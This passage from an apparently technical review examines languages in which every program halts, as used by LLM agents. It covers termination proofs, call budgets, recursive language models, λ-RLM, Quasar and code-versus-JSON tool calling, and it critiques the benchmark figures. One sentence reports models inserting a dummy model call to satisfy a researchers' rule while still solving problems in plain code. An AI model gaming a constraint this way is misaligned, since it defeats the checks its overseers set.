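which measures how much the order of the two operations matters. If the difference stays small over several passes, further evidence probably won't change the answer much, and the system stops. Guha and colleagues note that a small difference doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. They also don't prove that the difference always becomes small, so a runtime that used this test would still need a cap.

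*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) combines the two. Its agent revises a draft repeatedly and can stop early based on signals such as how much the meaning changes between drafts. A separate rule ends the loop after a maximum number of rounds regardless of the signals, and the termination proof uses only that rule. The paper drops an earlier claim that the drafts must converge.

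A developer can also estimate how many tries success should take. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) considers a language model that works with a program verifier through four stages. If each try completes the current stage with probability $\delta$, the process finishes with probability 1 and takes $4/\delta$ tries on average. With $\delta = 0.2$, that is 20 tries. If the tries are independent, a cap of 50 would cut off only about 0.6% of runs, so the formula can help a developer choose a cap. A cap is still necessary because $\delta$ may be zero, as when an agent tries to charge a cancelled card.

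#### Agents that should keep running

Some agents, such as one that watches an inbox or a server, must keep running to be useful. A limit on the total number of passes through their loop would eventually stop them needlessly. Productivity, the guarantee that each output arrives in finite time, suits them better. An endless outer loop that runs only terminating programs has this property if the model and tools always return. After each program, the runtime regains control and can read the next message or shut down if told to.

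A program that is waiting for a person's approval may never terminate, even if nothing has gone wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues exclude such runs from their termination theorem because no budget can make a person answer. The runtime can cancel the request after a deadline, but for an irreversible action it may be better to keep waiting.

The developer of an inbox agent can still limit its work by setting a budget for each message or each day instead of for the whole run. With a limit of ten model calls per message and five dollars per day, the agent can run for years, and a message that sends it into a loop uses at most ten calls.

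## How restricted languages perform in tests with language models

A language in which every program halts is useful to an agent only if models can still do their tasks in it. Several experiments bear on this, but most changed more than the language, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference in scores is due to the missing loops.

### Recursive language models

The most detailed comparison concerns long texts. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers get worse as the text grows, even below that limit. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a way around this. The runtime stores the text as a variable in a Python interpreter and shows the model only its length and its opening. The model writes Python that inspects the text, cuts it up and sends the pieces to further model calls. To sort a long list of questions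 by category, it might write:

```python
labels = []
for i in range(0, len(context), 50_000):
    piece = context[i:i + 50_000]
    labels.append(llm_query("Label each question:\n" + piece))
```

The runtime executes the program, returns a shortened version of the printed output and prompts the model for another program. This continues until the model stores its answer in a reserved variable. Nothing guarantees that the programs or this outer loop will end.

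Letting a model write programs that call a smaller model can improve its results a great deal. On OOLONG-Pairs, a test that requires finding all pairs of entries that meet some condition, GPT-5 scored 58.0 out of 100 with this method and 0.1 when it read the text directly.

"Recursive" here refers to sub-agents, not to functions that call themselves. At depth 0 a program can't call a model at all. At depth 1 it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the called model gets its own interpreter and can make calls of its own. Zhang and colleagues tried depths from 0 to 3:

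| Test and model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Questions about code, GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about code, Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and each sub-agent that writes code can introduce more. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper nesting led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and long delays.

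These results show how much capping the depth of sub-agents might lower scores. With a cap of 1, GPT-5 would have scored 18 points lower on the pairs test, though that test has only 20 questions. The results don't show how removing loops from programs would affect scores, because the models wrote full Python at every depth.

### λ-RLM

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, keep the idea of splitting the text but don't let the model write the program. Their system, λ-RLM, works in four steps:

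1. The runtime shows the model the first 500 characters of the input and its length. The model picks a task type from a menu of six: search, classification, aggregation, pairwise comparison, summary or multi-step search.
2. If the text is short enough for the model to read at once, the model answers directly.
3. Otherwise a planner, which is ordinary code, looks up the plan for that task type. It also calculates how many pieces to split the text into and how small the pieces must be.
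4. The runtime carries out the plan and calls the model only on the small pieces.

The plans consist of combinators, small ready-made functions that a program can put together. *Split* cuts a text into pieces, *peek* extracts a passage, and *cross* forms all pairs from two lists. The library also has *map*, *filter* and *reduce*. Let $k$ be the number of pieces, $m$ the largest piece that goes straight to the model, and $\oplus$ the operation that combines two partial results. The core of every plan is then

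$$\text{fix}\,\big(\lambda f.\lambda P.\;\text{if } |P| \le m \text{ then llm}\;P \text{ else reduce}\;(\oplus)\;(\text{map}\;f\;(\text{split}\;k\;P))\big)$$

In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, a user asks which of two categories is more common in a list of 1,000 questions. The list is 131,000 tokens long, but the model can read only 32,000 tokens at once. The planner divides the list into five pieces, the model counts the categories in each one, and ordinary code adds up the counts. Including the choice from the menu, this takes six model calls and costs \$0.17. The original method cost \$1.12 on the same question and gave the wrong answer.

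#### Why it halts

Roy and colleagues describe λ-RLM as a typed runtime and prove that it always halts, but the proof does not use types. The constant *fix* lets well-typed programs loop, and the Y combinator in the paper's title has no simple type. If a developer replaced *split* with a function that returns a list containing only the original text, a type checker would still accept the program because the new function has the same type. The program would then call itself on the same text forever.

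The program halts because the texts shrink. Define the rank of a text as

$$r(P) = \lceil \log_k(|P|/m) \rceil$$

which is the number of rounds of splitting it needs. The proof is an induction on the rank:

1. If $|P| \le m$, the runtime makes one model call, which returns by assumption.
2. Otherwise $P$ has some rank $r \ge 1$, so its length is at most $m k^r$. Each of its $k$ pieces has length at most $m k^{r-1}$ and therefore a lower rank.
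3. By the induction hypothesis, the calls on the pieces all end. *Map* and *reduce* then end too, because the list of pieces is finite and $\oplus$ always returns.

The fixpoint isn't even necessary. The planner knows the rank $d$ of the whole text before the run starts, so it could build the program one level at a time:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S_0 &= \text{llm}\\
S_{i+1} &= \lambda P.\;\text{if } |P| \le m \text{ then llm}\;P \text{ else reduce}\;(\oplus)\;(\text{map}\;S_i\;(\text{split}\;k\;P))
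\end{aligned}
$$

The term $S_d$ performs the same splitting without fix, and by Tait's theorem it halts if its constants do. A terminating language can therefore express this kind of recursive splitting, as long as something outside the program supplies the depth.

The number of model calls is $k^d + 1$, including one for the menu. The depth $d$ grows logarithmically with the length of the text, so the number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the length. Roy and colleagues call the formula exact, and it does hold for the counting example. A plan that filters out irrelevant pieces needs fewer calls, and a plan that summarizes needs more because the model also combines the partial summaries.

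Roy and colleagues are also wrong to claim that accuracy falls only as a power law as the text gets longer. If every piece must be right for the answer to be right, and the model handles each piece correctly with probability $a$, then $N$ pieces succeed with probability $a^N$. With $a = 0.9$, that is 59% for 5 pieces and about 0.5% for 50. Since $N$ grows with the length of the text, accuracy can fall exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. They derive this bound but then restate it as a power law, which would be correct only if the exponent were the number of levels instead of the number of pieces. Their proof of termination doesn't depend on this step.

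#### Results

Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with the original method on nine models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, which they sorted into weak, medium and strong. The four tests were finding a phrase in a long text, labeling and counting entries, the pairs test, and answering questions about code. λ-RLM scored higher in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and test: all 12 for the weak models, 11 of 12 for the medium ones and 6 of 12 for the strong ones.

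| Test | λ-RLM won | Average gain as stated (points) | Average gain from the nine scores (points) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a phrase | 8 of 9 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 3.6× |
| Labeling and counting | 7 of 9 | 18.3 | 14.3 | 4.2× |
| Pairs | 9 of 9 | 28.6 | 27.0 | 6.2× |
| Questions about code | 5 of 9 | 10.8 | 5.6 | 3.1× |

Roy and colleagues state larger gains than those calculated from the scores they list for each model. The fourth column shows the calculated gains. On either calculation, the gain is largest on the pairs test and smallest on the code questions.

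The weakest models benefited most from λ-RLM. Qwen3-8B averaged 13.8% when it wrote its own programs and 35.7% with λ-RLM. The higher score is about the same as the much larger Llama-3.3-70B achieved writing its own programs. For the three strong models, most of the gain came from the pairs test. On the other three tests, they averaged 52.4% with λ-RLM and 51.9% with free Python.

Free Python won 4 of the 9 comparisons on code questions. Roy and colleagues attribute this to strategies that a model can invent but their library can't express, such as splitting a file at function boundaries or going back to reread a file. However, the test had only 23 questions, so each was worth more than 4 points, and free Python won these four comparisons by 2.6 to 6.4 points.

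#### What the comparison leaves open

In λ-RLM, the model picks an item from a menu and answers questions about pieces of text. It never writes a program in a restricted language, so the results can't show how well models write such programs. The comparison also combines three changes, any of which could have raised the scores: a developer wrote the plan, a tested library replaced new code, and open-ended loops were removed.

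The pairs test illustrates the problem. λ-RLM's built-in plan has the model label each entry once and then forms the pairs by ordinary computation. A Python program can do the same with two nested loops, so the weak models probably failed because they didn't find this algorithm or made mistakes in coding it.

Roy and colleagues tried to measure what each part of their system contributes, using Qwen3-8B on the labeling and counting test. The full system scored 48.3%. When they let the model write free-form code, the score fell to 24.1%, and they conclude that the library of combinators is critical. But this variant is the original method, with the same score and running time as in the main comparison, so it removes the planner and the menu as well as the library.

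Choosing the number of pieces at random while keeping the library lowered the score to 31.5%, so a large part of the gain depends on the planner. Roy and colleagues say this confirms their theorem that two pieces require the least computation, but they also name two as one of the random choices that hurt accuracy.

A fairer test would have given the plans to the models that write Python. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems. GPT-5.2 solved 50.6% of them as a recursive language model and 65.6% when the prompt also explained how to break the problems down. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a stronger model working as a recursive language model, and Qwen3-8B's scores on unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%. Both models improved while still able to use all of Python.

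The baseline may also have been weaker than it should have been. *Think, But Don't Overthink* reports that leading models in the original experiments found a phrase in a long text almost every time, with or without recursion. In Roy and colleagues' test, the largest Llama model scored 52.4% with free Python and 35.2% when it read the text directly. Software faults can lower such scores. *$\pi^2$* (2026) reports that more than half of its run with the public package for recursive language models was incomplete because of an overflow problem.

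### A repeat with newer models

Roy and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and their results suggest that fixed plans help less as models improve. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) ran recursive language models with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in a version of Python without loops. They wanted a baseline that, like their own agents, couldn't run code on these tests, and they weren't studying the restriction itself.

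With full Python, the models often solved a problem by writing a program for it instead of passing parts of it to other model calls. Dahal and colleagues first required every program to contain a model call, but the models added a dummy call and kept solving the problem in code. The researchers then wrote a checker that allows only a short list of constructs. A program can assign variables, cut and join text, test whether two values are equal, choose between two values, and call a model on one prompt or a whole list of prompts at once. The checker rejects loops, function definitions, anonymous functions and all arithmetic.

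Every program in this language halts if its calls return, and the runtime limits each problem to 100 model calls. The restricted version solved 76.7% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.3% with GPT-5.5 and 66.7% with Opus 4.8. But Dahal and colleagues report no scores for full Python on the same puzzles, so the restriction's effect on accuracy is unknown.

On LongCoT-mini, Opus 4.8 kept trying to compute in the restricted language, and Dahal and colleagues report only the model's score with full Python, 64.3%. Each combination of model and test therefore has a score for only one version of the language. Even a comparison with both scores would have overstated how much removing recursion lowers performance, because the restricted language also lacks addition and loops over finite lists.

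### Quasar

In *Quasar*, Mell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared full Python with a restricted version on the same tasks. A Quasar program can call external Python functions, choose between two branches, and repeat work with *fold*, which goes through a finite list and updates a running value. It can't call itself. Quasar programs therefore halt if the external functions do, although Mell and colleagues chose the design for other reasons.

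The model doesn't write Quasar itself. It writes a subset of Python with function calls, local variables, `if` and `for`, and a compiler translates the result. The subset has no classes, and `while` is not among the constructs that Mell and colleagues list. The main work of the compiler is to turn loops that change variables into folds. For example, this loop checks whether a list of pages contains the target of task C:

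```python
found = False
for page in pages:
    if is_target(page):
        found = True
```

The variable `found` becomes the running value, and the loop becomes

$$\text{fold}\;\text{pages}\;\text{False}\;\big(\lambda \text{found}.\lambda \text{page}.\;\text{if is\_target}\;\text{page then True else found}\big)$$

Mell and colleagues had GPT-5 write programs for 1,000 questions about images (GQA) and for the AgentDojo tasks. In one condition it could use all of Python, and in another its instructions limited it to the subset. In a third, it received the compiler's error messages and could try again.

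| Condition | Programs that ran, GQA | Correct, GQA | Programs that ran, AgentDojo | Correct, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Python | 99.6% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 64.5% |
| Subset | 97.9% | 71.4% | 82.8% | 63.4% |
| Subset with error messages | 99.5% | 72.3% | 89.2% | 67.7% |

The restriction lowered scores by 0.4 points on the image questions and by 1.1 points (one task out of 93) on AgentDojo. In the last row, the model had extra attempts that it didn't have with full Python, so the higher scores there don't show that the subset is better.

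These are the best available figures on how much performance models lose when they write in a terminating language, and they are encouraging. But the tasks need only short scripts, such as ones that look through the objects in a photograph or the emails in an inbox. Mell and colleagues don't report how many of the full-Python programs used `while` or recursion. If few did, the test mainly shows that models can follow instructions to avoid features they rarely need.

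#### What Quasar gains

Quasar separates a program's internal computation from its external calls, and it can run the internal steps in any order without changing the result. This is one of the advantages Turner claimed for total languages. The interpreter can therefore run ahead, collect all the external calls whose inputs are known, and ask the user to approve them together. If a loop calls a tool on each of ten files, the user sees one request instead of ten.

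Among programs that ran successfully, batching approvals reduced the number of approval requests by an average of 26% on both sets of tasks. Running independent calls in parallel reduced running time by 18% on the image questions and 27% on AgentDojo. About half the tasks gained nothing from batching approvals, because each call depended on the one before.

Quasar can also handle uncertain answers. If an image model can't determine whether a drink contains alcohol, the interpreter follows both branches of the `if` and keeps both results. The absence of open-ended loops helps, because an uncertain `while` condition could keep the interpreter running forever. Mell and colleagues aimed to have the correct answer among the results at least 90% of the time, and on average they succeeded. But the interpreter had more than one possible answer for 58% of the image questions and 84% of the AgentDojo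 tasks.

Mell and colleagues also replaced Python with Quasar inside a recursive language model and ran it on 80 research questions, each with about 100 documents. Approval requests fell by 97% and running time by 93%, since such programs make many independent model calls. This experiment was close to the comparison that λ-RLM lacks, because the model wrote its own programs instead of picking a plan from a menu. It wrote them in Python, and the compiler translated them into Quasar. But for this experiment they report only approvals and running time, not how many questions the agent answered correctly.

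### Code against JSON calls

Code may keep some of its advantage over single tool calls without open-ended loops. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared Python scripts with JSON calls on 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using 309 tasks from a standard benchmark. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the models. Two versions of GPT-5.6 improved the most, by 10.6 points each.

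Averaged over all 14 models, code scored 77.0% and JSON 78.6%. JSON's lead comes from three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 20 to 27 points lower with code than with JSON. They often wrote the two characters `\n` where a line break belonged, which caused syntax errors. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON.

Patel and colleagues attribute the failure to older generations of models, but GPT-5.4-mini had the problem and is newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't. The same instructions worked for some models and not others, so a developer would have to test each model before switching it to code.

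Code had its clearest advantage in tasks that need many similar calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made all the required calls when there were 70 or fewer, but it succeeded on 75% of the tasks that needed 72 calls and none of those that needed 100. Its Python scripts made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such limit with JSON. A loop over a finite list is enough for these tasks, as it is for task A, so a terminating language could keep this advantage.

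The benchmark's tools only repeat the arguments they receive, so it doesn't test whether a program can react to what its tools return. In one task, the model must find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side length of a square, but the circle tool returns the radius, so the script has to calculate the circumference itself. An agent that retries failed payments or follows links depends on real answers from its tools, so these results may not apply to tasks B and C.

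### Writing an unfamiliar language

Models have been trained on almost no code in a new language such as λ-Tool. Mell and colleagues found that models had trouble writing Quasar directly, but report no scores for this. A subset of Python uses syntax that models have already learned, so they have to learn only what to leave out.

Even Quasar's subset is harder for smaller models to write in. GPT-4.1-nano wrote programs that ran without errors for 92% of the image questions, and it answered 65% correctly. After Mell and colleagues trained it on 900 programs written by GPT-5, these figures rose to 99% and 71%. They tested it on only 100 questions, and the training may have improved its programs in other ways too.

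Restricting what the model writes can also make coding skill less important. In tests by Roy and colleagues, Codestral-22B, a model trained for coding, scored 28 points higher than Mistral-7B when both wrote unrestricted Python. The gap was 16 points when they used λ-RLM's menu. The remaining gap may have little to do with code, since the larger model may also be better at reading the pieces of text.

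#### Types during writing

A runtime could also prevent type errors while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In type-constrained decoding, the runtime removes the tokens that can't lead to a well-typed program, and the model chooses among the rest. In task A, once the model has written `send(`, the runtime would block a customer as the argument but allow a call to `reminder`.

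The runtime has to look ahead to avoid dead ends. Suppose the payment tool needs a permit and the program has already used its only one. No correct program can continue from `pay(`, so the runtime has to block `pay` before the model starts writing it. General recursion would always let the model finish the program, but only by passing an argument that never returns, such as the looping term $\text{fix}\,(\lambda x.\,x)$, which has every type.

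Zhao and colleagues contrast LMQL, a query language for models, with their own LACUNA. LMQL restricts the choice of tokens so that the output meets declared constraints on its type, length or form, while LACUNA checks the code only after the model has written it. Checking afterwards works with models that a developer can reach only through a company's interface, which usually gives no control over individual tokens. However, each rejected program requires another model call.

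In the Quasar experiment, returning error messages raised the share of AgentDojo tasks solved from 63.4% to 67.7%. Mell and colleagues didn't try constrained decoding, so their results don't show whether it would do better.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates how much removing recursion hurts performance. The tests of SPA and ELBA do not either, since their agents completed fewer tasks because of policies on information flow. To isolate the effect, an experiment would have the same model write its own programs in two versions of Python that differ only in whether they allow `while` and recursive functions. The tools, instructions, examples and number of attempts would have to be the same.

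Some of the tasks would also have to require open-ended repetition, such as searching a site of unknown size. An agent limited to bounded loops could search 100 pages in one program, return the unvisited links and continue in the next program. It might succeed just as often but use more model calls, so the experimenters would have to measure cost and time as well as successes. They should also record why any restricted run failed, since a search that reached its limit needs a different remedy from a program that the checker rejected.

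Until someone runs such an experiment, Quasar's results are the best guide. They suggest that GPT-5 scores at most about a point lower when it writes short scripts without open-ended loops for everyday tasks. The drop could be larger for long searches and other tasks where the amount of work isn't known in advance, but nobody has measured it.
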